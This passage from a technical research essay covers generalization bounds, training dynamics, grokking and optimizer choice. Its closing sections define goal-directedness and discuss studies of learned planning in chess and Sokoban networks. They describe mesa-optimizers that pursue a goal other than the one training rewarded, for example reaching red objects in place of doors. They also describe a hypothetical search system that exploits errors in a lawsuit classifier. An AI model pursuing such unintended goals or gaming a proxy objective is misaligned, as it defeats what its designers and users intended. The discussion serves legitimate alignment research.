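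$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{s}{\lambda} - 1 + \frac{(w-w_0)^2}{\lambda} + \log\frac{\lambda}{s}\right)$$

to the divergence. Take $\lambda = 1$ and a weight that has moved by 1. If it tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 4.6 nats. If it tolerates 0.1, it adds 2.3. Over a million weights, the flatter solution saves 2.3 million nats. But the divergence also grows with the distance from $w_0$, so a flat solution far from the center of the prior can still have a poor bound. Rescaling a network changes both its distance and its noise tolerance, so the rescaling objection to flatness applies here too.

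To use compression instead, we choose a prior that roughly halves a network's probability for every extra bit in its file. For a file of $C$ bits, the divergence is then about $C\log 2 + 2\log C$ nats, where the second term comes from marking the end of the file. For 10,000 bits, this is 6,950 nats. The guarantee then applies to one particular network rather than to a random draw. Spreading $Q$ over many equally good networks can lower the divergence further, by the amount that bits-back coding recovers.

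### From handwritten digits to language models

For a long time, the bounds for realistic networks were *vacuous*, meaning they allowed an error of 100% or more. Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first useful bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights on 55,000 handwritten digits, to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Then they ran a second optimization that adjusted the center and width of $Q$ to minimize the bound. They centered the prior on the random starting weights, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data.

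The resulting bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the random networks' error on held-out images was about 3%. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons, the divergence was 5,144 nats. Training the same architecture on random labels gave a divergence of 201,131 nats and a vacuous bound.

Later work mostly used compression. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who compressed a network with millions of weights and bounded its error on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%.

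Generalization bounds are harder to prove for language models, because the tokens in a document aren't independent and the loss on a single token can be arbitrarily large. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that earlier bounds, which treated whole documents as the examples, required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged its performance. Their bound works token by token and caps the loss on any token by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

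For a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, they calculate that the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound on the loss is about 3.8 nats. This is nearly double the training loss but far below the roughly 11 nats that uniform guessing would give. On Pythia models, the bound became tighter as the models grew, partly because the loss varied less from token to token.

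The largest term in this bound is the description length per training token, in nats, multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. At 20 tokens per weight, this term is about 1.5 nats for a 4-bit code and 0.4 for a 1-bit code. The requential code helps so much because it uses only around one bit per weight. Qiu and colleagues used it to get a tighter bound than a hypothetical 4-bit quantization with no loss of accuracy would give. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, because the complexity penalty rose faster than the training loss fell.

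Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to training in which a language model generates answers and an automatic checker rewards the correct ones. They started from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Because they could build the prior around this base model, they had to encode only the change to its weights. They first trained a large change, then trained a student to imitate the result by adjusting just 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels.

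The students' files were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long. For mathematics, a 7,726-bit file and 456,285 problems give a margin of about 9 percentage points, and measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems adds another two points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The guarantee assumes that the base model hadn't seen the training problems, which is hard to confirm for public datasets.

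All of these guarantees apply to a randomized, rounded or distilled version of a network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that the guarantees may not hold for the original network. They propose a different bound, based on dividing the possible inputs into regions, and compute it for 30 unmodified image classifiers. For one classifier with a 20% error rate on validation images, the bound on its error is 30%.

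However, the version they compute depends on the training error and the number of training images in each region, but not on the network's complexity. As stated, it can't hold for every network that depends on the training data, because a lookup table with the right label for every training image and a wrong label for everything else would get the same guarantee as a good classifier. Without a penalty for complexity, such a bound is valid only if the images used to compute it played no part in training.

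### Whether a bound can rank two mechanisms

A network with a lower bound can still have a higher test error. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) describes five language models fine-tuned on four datasets to judge whether an AI's response is safe. One method was LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small add-on to the weights, and another used a much more compact add-on. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the bound for LoRA was a vacuous 100%, while the bounds for the compact method were between 17% and 23%. Yet the compact method's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. LoRA's bound was poor because its files took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, not because it generalized badly.

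In some cases, calculating a bound more carefully would not make it informative. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs networks trained by gradient descent that generalize well, with decision boundaries that are simple overall but complicated at a microscopic scale. It proves that uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error for many networks at once, are nearly vacuous for these networks. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same settings.

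The ranking also depends on the prior. Suppose there are 1,000 training episodes in the corridor, and the prior gives "go to the coin" a probability of 0.9 and "move right" a probability of 0.1. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for "go to the coin" and 5.1 for "move right". If we swap the probabilities, the margins swap too. Both pairs of bounds are valid, and the true error on new episodes of the same kind is zero for both rules.

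*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* plays down this freedom when the prior favors short programs, because the constant in the invariance theorem is typically a few kilobytes, while training sets can run to terabytes. This argument works for judging whether the guarantee is useful, but not for ranking two mechanisms. The files of Zhu and colleagues' students are all smaller than a kilobyte, so a change of programming language could easily reverse a ranking. We could instead take the distribution of starting weights as the prior. The bound would then rank the corridor rules by their volume, but only the evidence for the volume hypothesis would give us reason to expect training to follow that ranking.

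Even with a perfect prior, a PAC-Bayes bound wouldn't apply to out-of-distribution behavior, because it only covers new examples from the training distribution. Finzi and colleagues' bound is even narrower, covering only new draws of the next token in contexts that already occurred in training.

Zhu and colleagues have a version for other kinds of problem, but it requires labeled examples of those problems, and the description length drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary test that doesn't depend on simplicity. When they tried each student on the other three subjects, the mathematics student transferred best, although its file was more than twice as long as the programming student's. Four students trained on different data can't establish a trend, but the shortest description didn't give the best transfer here.

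Finally, the bound holds for any procedure that picks the network, whether SGD, guess and check, or a person setting the weights by hand. Zhu and colleagues use this freedom to search with a large model and count only the bits of the small one. But it also means the bound gives no information about which mechanism SGD tends to find. Some bounds do use the optimizer. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) uses how quickly SGD converges to derive a bound that doesn't grow with the size of the network. That bound only covers data that a straight line, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, can separate.

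### What the bounds do explain

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* defends PAC-Bayes bounds as an explanation of why huge networks generalize at all. Classical bounds give no useful guarantee for a large network because they cover the whole class of functions it can represent, and that class is too flexible. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the solution training found and how probable it was under the prior, so adding more possible solutions doesn't in itself weaken the guarantee.

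The paper illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. When the data has a simple pattern, the polynomial fits a simple curve, because low-degree terms are penalized least. It can also memorize pure noise, as a large network can, by using the high-degree terms to fit every point. In this view, the soft inductive bias that matters is a preference for compressible solutions.

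This is a strong argument about generalization to similar data. It also meets Zhang and colleagues' test that a measure of generalization should distinguish networks trained on real labels from networks trained on random ones. Dziugaite and Roy's divergences differ by a factor of 39 between the two. But the bounds only show that a compressible solution will generalize if training finds one. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why trained language models have low complexity. And a preference for compressible solutions favors one mechanism over another only if the first compresses to a shorter file in the code that describes the preference, which nobody can determine from the bound.

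### Correlations across thousands of networks

A measure can help predict generalization even if it guarantees nothing. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings. They compared more than 40 measures, drawn from theoretical bounds and experiments, with how well the networks generalized. Several measures looked promising, but others failed surprisingly, even though many had seemed to work in papers that tested only a few networks.

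The main difficulty is that a training setting can affect both the measure and generalization. Suppose a larger step size makes networks flatter and also improves their accuracy for some unrelated reason. Flatness will then predict accuracy across the whole collection, even if flatness doesn't affect accuracy. The correlation disappears among networks trained with the same step size. Jiang and colleagues therefore controlled for training settings when they computed their statistics.

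Later work hasn't settled on a best measure. In the contest described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), participants proposed measures and the organizers supplied the trained networks, because training enough networks for rigorous comparisons had required so much computation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still describes the many proposed measures as varying in success.

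In these studies, a measure succeeds if it predicts the *generalization gap*, the difference between performance on the training set and on an unseen test set. Both corridor rules have a gap of zero when the test episodes resemble the training episodes. A measure that predicted the gap perfectly would therefore give both rules the same value.

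## What the course of training adds to the choice

Sharpness, volume, the LLC, description length and PAC-Bayes bounds all score a finished network. But training may reach one of two equally good solutions because of where it started or which feature it learned first. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* calls training path dependent when small changes to the training process can greatly change how the final network behaves out of distribution. If path dependence is strong, a theory of inductive bias has to account for the order in which a network learns its features.

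### Stronger patterns first

The order of learning is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network. Levine presents a solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. The correlations between inputs and outputs split into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. In a network with two layers, the amount $a$ that the network has learned of a pattern is the product of one weight from each layer. If these two weights start out equal,

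$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale.

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so while both are tiny, $a$ barely changes even though the error $s-a$ is large. $a$ grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$, which is faster for stronger patterns, and levels off as it approaches $s$. If $a$ starts at 0.001, patterns with strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5 are half learned after $1.9\tau$, $3.5\tau$ and $6.2\tau$. If it starts at one millionth, the times are $3.6\tau$, $6.9\tau$ and $13.1\tau$, so a smaller starting value spreads the learning times further apart.

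The training loss therefore falls in steps. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the network stays near a saddle point for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale, then moves to the next one comparatively quickly. On each plateau, it computes the best approximation possible using only the strongest patterns. Levine cites work by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that finds stages in some nonlinear networks too, where the time spent at each stage depends on how many inputs the network has to combine at once.

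If training continues until the network has learned every pattern, the order in which it learned them does not affect the final function. The order matters if training stops early, or if a feature the network learns early makes it unnecessary to learn another.

### When an early feature already fits the data

The corridor shows how this happens, once the network has two layers. Replace the weights with squares, $w = u^2$ and $b = v^2$, and train $u$ and $v$ with squared loss to give a score of 6. With small steps, and $r = 6 - kw - b$ for the remaining error,

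$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 4kwr, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 4br.$$

The same error drives the growth of both weights, so whichever grows faster leaves less error to drive the other. Dividing one equation by the other gives $w/w_0 = (b/b_0)^k$, where $w_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting values.

Suppose $k = 2$ and both weights start at 0.0001. The two-layer network ends training at $w = 2.99$ and $b = 0.02$, so it relies almost entirely on the coin. The one-layer network, starting from zero, ends at $w = 2.4$ and $b = 1.2$, so it also favors the coin, but the second layer makes that preference much stronger.

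The second layer also makes the starting values matter more. If $w$ starts at $10^{-8}$ and $b$ at 0.01, the training loss still reaches zero, but training ends at $w = 0.004$ and $b = 5.99$, and the agent moves right wherever the coin is.

This network is a small case of a *diagonal linear network*, in which each input has its own chain of weights. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove that with suitable step sizes, gradient descent and SGD converge to an exact fit that depends on the starting weights and the steps. Small starting weights lead to nearly sparse fits, which rely mostly on a few inputs. Finite steps act like a slight change in the starting weights, and this change vanishes as the steps shrink.

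### Where training stops among exact fits

The two corridor rules compute different functions, but the starting point can also affect which way of computing the same function a network learns. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher". Both have one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs, and SGD uses each example only once. Rotating the student's weights among its neurons leaves the output unchanged, so there is a continuous family of perfect students. With six student neurons and three teacher neurons, this family has 12 dimensions.

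Bocchi and colleagues prove that training reaches the perfect student closest to the starting weights. Training changes how strongly the student's neurons overlap with the teacher's, but a matrix that describes the orientation of these overlaps stays constant, so its initial value is enough to predict the final weights. The proof assumes very high-dimensional inputs, small steps and labels without noise.

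The starting weights have a more limited effect in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026). A two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function, which increases in one direction of the input space. Two neurons can represent it only if one points in that direction and the other in the opposite direction. With four or more neurons, there are also infinitely many exact fits whose neurons point elsewhere and cancel each other's nonlinear parts. All the gradients are zero at these fits, so SGD would stay at any of them if it started there.

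But if the initialization is small enough, SGD turns every neuron towards one of the two directions. While the network's output is still close to zero, the error is almost entirely the target function, and it pulls every neuron along the target's direction with a strength that doesn't depend on the neuron's own direction. The neurons grow large enough to fit the data only later, and Tsikouras and colleagues prove that this growth doesn't undo the alignment.

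The starting weights still determine how much each neuron contributes. If the relevant part of one neuron's starting weights is twice as large as another's, and both neurons converge to the same direction, the first ends up contributing about four times as much. A static measure could have predicted the alignment, because the aligned fits need the least total neuron strength, but it couldn't have predicted how much each neuron contributes.

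Noise can erase the influence of the starting weights. In Bocchi's setting, every example has zero gradient at a perfect solution, so training stops at the first one it reaches. With noisy labels, the gradients keep fluctuating, and the weights can drift from one perfect solution to another.

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained linear networks to copy their input, with noise added to the labels. In one dimension with two layers, the network multiplies the input by $m_1$ and then by $m_2$, and any pair with $m_1m_2 = 1$ is optimal. The gradient fluctuations are proportional to $m_1^2 + m_2^2$, which is 16.06 for the pair 4 and 1/4 but only 2 for the pair 1 and 1. SGD quickly reaches the set of optimal pairs, then slowly drifts along it to $m_1 = m_2 = 1$ or $m_1 = m_2 = -1$.

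With more dimensions, the first layer stretches coordinates with noisier labels more, and the second layer shrinks them back. If the labels for one coordinate have 16 times the noise variance of another's, the first layer stretches that coordinate $16^{1/4} = 2$ times as much. Weight decay pulls the layers towards copying the input unchanged, but not all the way. The result also depends on the parametrization. Each layer adds a learned matrix to a fixed connection that already copies the input. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each learned matrix with a product of two, the products collapsed to zero, although the network could still represent the same functions.

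These predictions come from adding the expected squared batch gradient to the loss, which also explains why SGD sometimes prefers flat solutions. Arditi and colleagues don't yet know when this method predicts training correctly. Their theory covers linear networks with fresh data and a constant step size, and its predictions were inaccurate when the inputs and the label noise varied most along different axes. Some of the runs took two million steps, so a shorter run might end before the noise had removed the influence of the starting point.

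### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step, even after the network fits the data. A well-known explanation of grokking by Varma and colleagues (2023) relies on this. As *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) recounts, they describe a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one. The network learns to memorize first, but the generalizing mechanism can reach the same training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favors it.

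This depends on the amount of data. Suppose memorizing takes one unit of squared weight per training example, while a general rule takes 400 units however many examples there are. With 1,000 examples, the general rule takes less squared weight. With only 100, memorizing takes less, and weight decay does not push the network to switch to the general rule.

The two-layer corridor network shows where the delay comes from. We can add weight decay, which shrinks $u$ and $v$ at a rate $\gamma$, to the unlucky start with $k = 2$ that ended at "move right". The error raises $\log w$ twice as fast as $\log b$, so it doesn't change the ratio $w/b^2$. Decay shrinks $b^2$ faster than $w$, so the ratio grows as $e^{2\gamma t}$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the network fits the data by about $t = 0.5$ and moves right until about $t = 371$. Then it switches to "go to the coin", which needs half as much squared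 weight. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the switch takes ten times as long. The training loss stays close to zero throughout the wait.

Weight decay favors the mechanism that needs smaller weights, whether or not it's the one the designer wanted. By the same calculation, the network moves towards "move right" when $k = 1/2$.

Experiments on modular addition show a similar dependence on weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight decay settings, with modulus 97. All ten networks generalized at a decay of 0.1, after an average of 12,700 steps, and at 1.0, after an average of 2,100. None generalized at 0.01 or below, only three did at 2.0, and none did at 5.0, where the decay was too strong. The theory predicts a constant delay after adjusting for the decay rate and the fall in weight size. The adjusted delay fell from 625 to 434 over the working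 range, so the theory is only roughly right.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracks 20 runs. In 14 of them there was a clear delay between memorization and generalization, and in all 14 the weights were smaller at generalization than at memorization. The size of the weights at memorization didn't predict when a network would generalize, but how fast they shrank did. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares six configurations and finds that the choice of activation function changes how fast the weights shrink, but not the size at which networks generalize.

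Networks can generalize without their weights shrinking, however. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and saw them generalize while their weights grew. Golechha (2024) saw something similar with handwritten digits and concluded, according to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), that weight size is only correlated with grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports growing weights in modular arithmetic and presents them as a counterexample to the efficiency account.

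Grokking can happen while the weights grow, so it doesn't always require them to shrink. The generalizing mechanism could still be more efficient, meaning that it needs smaller weights than the memorizing one to produce the same outputs, since weights can grow simply because the outputs do. A better test would compare memorizing and generalizing networks at equal loss. These results show that something other than weight decay can drive the change from memorizing to generalizing. One candidate is the logistic loss, which can favor weights that give a large score for their size even without decay, as it does in the one-layer corridor network.

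Tian uses algebra to show how training on modular addition could favor solutions with fewer hidden neurons. The number of hidden neurons a solution uses is called its *order*. Tian proves that if multiplying a lower-order solution by another factor, in a suitable algebra, gives a higher-order one, then a path of zero training loss connects the two. Weight decay can then move the network along that path. Training may not take the path, though, because the weights might have to grow along the way. The experiments are consistent with the idea, since stronger decay shifted networks towards solutions with fewer neurons per frequency, until it was so strong that all the weights collapsed to zero. Tian hasn't proved that such a path leads away from pure memorization.

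### Different optimizers, different solutions

If stronger patterns come first only because their gradients are larger, an optimizer that ignores gradient size should change the order. Muon, which developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, nearly does this. It splits the gradient of each weight matrix into its singular directions and gives them all the same strength. In a deep linear network, a simplified version called spectral gradient descent learns all the patterns at once and finishes the weak ones first because the weights need to change less to fit them.

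Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested the consequences on images of handwritten digits. To each image they added one bright pixel whose position also revealed the label. When they later made the digit and the pixel disagree, networks trained by SGD mostly classified by the digit, and networks trained by Muon mostly classified by the pixel. But when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature, SGD did worse than Muon. Learning the strongest feature first therefore helps only if that is the feature the designer wants.

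Another experiment shows the effect on mechanisms more directly. A linear network connected seven input sources to seven output destinations through a shared hidden layer. Every pairing of source and destination required the same simple mapping, but the network was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fit the training data perfectly. The SGD network also got the other 35 pairings right, and its shared layer had an effective rank of four, as the task requires. The spectral descent network had memorized the training pairings separately. Its shared layer had a much higher rank, and it did poorly on the other pairings.

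Noise can partly restore the order. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that Muon in effect keeps only the sign of the error for each pattern, and that small batches sometimes get the sign wrong. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.1 gives the right sign 54% of the time, for an average step of 0.08. An error of 0.2 gives an average step of 0.16. The average step is again proportional to the error, so strong patterns grow faster. For a network with $L$ layers, the approximate equation is

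$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{1-1/L}(s-a).$$

The separation between patterns is weak with two layers and grows stronger with depth. Jacobs and Burkholz also found that smaller batches gave representations with lower effective rank in vision and language models. But small batches may not be enough to recover a shared mechanism, since spectral gradient descent used batches in the experiment with seven sources and still memorized.

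SGD found the shared mechanism and spectral gradient descent found the memorizing one, even though the architecture, data and final training loss were the same. A score that doesn't depend on the optimizer must give the same ranking for both optimizers, so it is wrong for one of them.

### How a tiny region can attract many runs

The volume hypothesis, which Pakman and colleagues tested, is that training is more likely to end in a larger region. But the number of runs that reach a region depends on how many starting points lead there, which can be many even when the region is small.

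The two-layer corridor network shows how large the difference can be. When $u$ and $v$ are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and $k = 2$, fewer than one in $10^{33}$ of the random draws that fit the data move right, because this rule needs larger weights and the starting distribution makes large weights extremely rare. Yet gradient descent without weight decay ends at "move right" in about 3% of runs, because training can move small weights to values that random sampling would almost never produce. The volume measure ranks the rules correctly but underestimates how often training finds the rarer one by more than 31 orders of magnitude.

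In Tsikouras's setting, training always leads to the smaller set of exact fits, those with aligned neurons. For example, a network might have 100-dimensional inputs and four neurons, two with positive output weights and two with negative ones. If we count rescaled copies as one, the aligned fits form a two-dimensional family and the others form a 100-dimensional family. A random choice from all the exact fits would almost never have aligned neurons, but SGD from small initial weights comes arbitrarily close to alignment.

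Gradient noise can also attract training to sets that have no volume. According to *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a talk from CBMM, a research center at MIT, SGD can't separate two neurons once they become identical. A random start never has identical neurons, but noise can still draw training towards that state. Suppose each batch multiplies the difference between two neurons by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average gradient pushes the neurons apart. But one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 0.9, so after 100 steps it has typically shrunk to about half a percent of its original size.

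Conversely, a good solution can exist that almost no training runs reach. The bred Picbreeder networks, with their tidy internal structure, are an example. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of such networks, randomized most of the weights and trained them again. The retrained networks were partly symmetric inside, but none recovered the original solution.

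Do and colleagues had more success when they started with a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. To score the results, they changed one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their method scored above zero, while three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth. Scores were higher with Muon than with Adam, the reverse of what Dragutinović's results might suggest. But Muon also reached a lower training loss, so these weren't equally good solutions.

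### When a score for the finished network should predict training

A static score is most likely to predict the choice when training can move between the competing solutions after it has fit the data, and when something keeps pushing it in the direction the score measures. With weight decay, the right score is the size of the weights, and with noisy labels it's the size of the gradient fluctuations. Training also has to last long enough. In the two-layer corridor network with $\gamma = 0.01$, weight size correctly predicts "go to the coin" after $t = 371$, whatever happens earlier, but the solution in a run that stops at $t = 100$ may still depend on where the run started.

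A score for ranking solutions has to match the mechanism that drives training toward one of them. For $k = 2$, the Hessian's top eigenvalue in this network is 48 when the agent relies only on the coin and 24 when it always moves right. A ranking by flatness would therefore favor "move right", but training with small, noiseless steps rarely reaches that solution, and training with weight decay eventually moves away from it.

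Without such a force, the prediction has to include the starting point. Such a prediction can be just as exact, as Bocchi's conserved quantity shows, but it applies to a particular run. The probability of a mechanism is the sum of the probabilities of all the starting points that lead to it. Changing only the scale of the starting weights can change this probability. In the corridor network, reducing their standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the share of runs that end at "move right" from about 3% to 0.3%, without changing the loss surface.

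Researchers can check how much the course of training matters by training small networks with different initial weight scales, batch sizes and optimizers, and counting how often each mechanism appears. If a mechanism's share changes with one of these settings, a score that ignores that setting can't predict the share. It's less clear what to expect for large language models, because their training usually ends while the loss is still falling. Weight decay and noise may not have had time to move the network toward one of several equally good solutions.

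## Goal-directed and heuristic solutions: definitions and the arguments about which is simpler

Some AI safety researchers argue that training will tend to produce networks with goals, because pursuing a goal is a simpler strategy than following thousands of separate heuristics. To assess this argument, we need a way to tell the two kinds of network apart and a measure of simplicity that is related to which networks training finds.

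### Three definitions of goal-directedness

**Internal search.** *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it, not on its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

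**A represented outcome.** A weaker definition requires only that the network represents an outcome and chooses actions by whether they lead to it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard for planning, under which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. A heuristic solution maps situations to actions using rules that don't represent an outcome.

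**Predictable behavior.** MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave the internals aside. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that the goal helps predict what it does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision among $k$ options it is

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\right] + \log k, \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}.$$

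Here $d$ is the action the system takes in situation $s$, and $U$ is the utility that expresses the goal. $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted behavior of a system that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. The term $\log k$ subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess.

Suppose a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away, since the position of the cheese predicts its behavior just as well.

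### A thermostat, a copied planner and a set of habits

The definitions disagree about some simple systems:

| System | Searches internally | Represents an outcome and selects actions by it | Behavior fits a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | In part | Yes |
| Lookup table copied from a planner | No | No | Yes, where the table has entries |
| Large set of heuristics | No | No | Yes, where the heuristics work well |

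A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 degrees. The goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts all its decisions, so the thermostat gets the highest possible MEG score. It also stores a target. But if someone connected its switch to an air conditioner, it would keep cooling a cold room, because it never checks which action leads to the target.

The lookup table makes the same moves as the planner that filled it in, so no test on the situations it covers can distinguish them. If we then block a corridor that was open when the table was made, the planner finds another route, but the table sends the agent into the wall. A large set of heuristics might include one for going around walls, so we would need a more unusual obstacle to distinguish the set from a planner.

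Systems can also search without behaving as if they had a coherent goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to cause a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This is internal search with an explicit objective. But given enough proposals, they expect the system to exploit errors in the classifier, for example by having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than find cunning ways to prevent lawsuits.

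In the corridor, a strategy's MEG depends on which goal we measure it against. When the coin is always on the right, "move right" and "go to the coin" both score 0.69 for the goal of approaching the coin. If the coin is equally likely to be on either side, "go to the coin" still scores 0.69 and "move right" scores 0. But "move right" scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the right end, so by this definition it is just as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the variables and situations the researcher chooses. In the extreme case, every deterministic system gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

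*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioral measures depend on how we formalize goals and agents, and internal probes depend on how we interpret the internal states. To predict behavior out of distribution, however, we can ask the narrower question of whether the network will still act to bring about an outcome once its usual actions stop producing it. The definition based on represented outcomes addresses this question most directly, and researchers can test it by changing the representation.

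Behavioral tests sometimes need this kind of internal evidence, because an agent that fails to reach its target may have no goal, or may be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore decodes a map of a grid world from the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and judges the agent's moves against both that map and the real grid.

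### Having a goal and having the intended goal

A network can be goal-directed and still have the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues use *mesa-optimizer* for a network that is itself an optimizer and *mesa-objective* for its objective, as distinct from the *base objective* that training rewards. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors later turn blue and other objects are red, an agent with the goal "reach something red" will navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors. An agent that has only memorized turns will reach neither the doors nor the red objects, except by luck.

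The compression argument is about whether a network has a goal, and the counting argument assumes it has one and is about which goal that is. Showing that training favors goal-directed networks would therefore not establish which goals they have.

### Planning and heuristics in trained networks

Researchers have found good evidence of learned planning in networks that play games. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network can choose strong moves without external search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network on hard puzzles with a single winning line. A simple probe of its activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Patching activations from a slightly altered board into the square where that later move would land cut the probability of the correct first move from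 50% to 13% on average. Patching most other squares had much less effect, so the network was using information about the future move to choose the present one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found look-ahead of up to seven moves, although this varied a lot between positions.

The same network also has strong heuristics, which can override its planning. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move appeared in a middle layer, but later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, and when the researchers pushed the activations away from a preference for safe play, the network chose the winning move in 71.7% of them.

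The most detailed account of learned planning concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of its rules. They decoded the network's planned routes for the boxes, watched it revise routes that turned out to be blocked, and changed its behavior by editing the plan.

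Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan in particular groups of activations and worked out how the weights extend it, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Erasing what these groups had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining groups. They conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They also found a small, harmless mismatch with the base objective. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the activations that represent its plan don't encode the length of a route. The agent tends to take short routes only because these connect to a target first.

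Other networks seem to rely on heuristics even where a neat algorithm exists. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers and promote answers that fit. These results show that training can produce both kinds of mechanism, but not what makes one more likely than the other.

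### Whether varied tasks reward search

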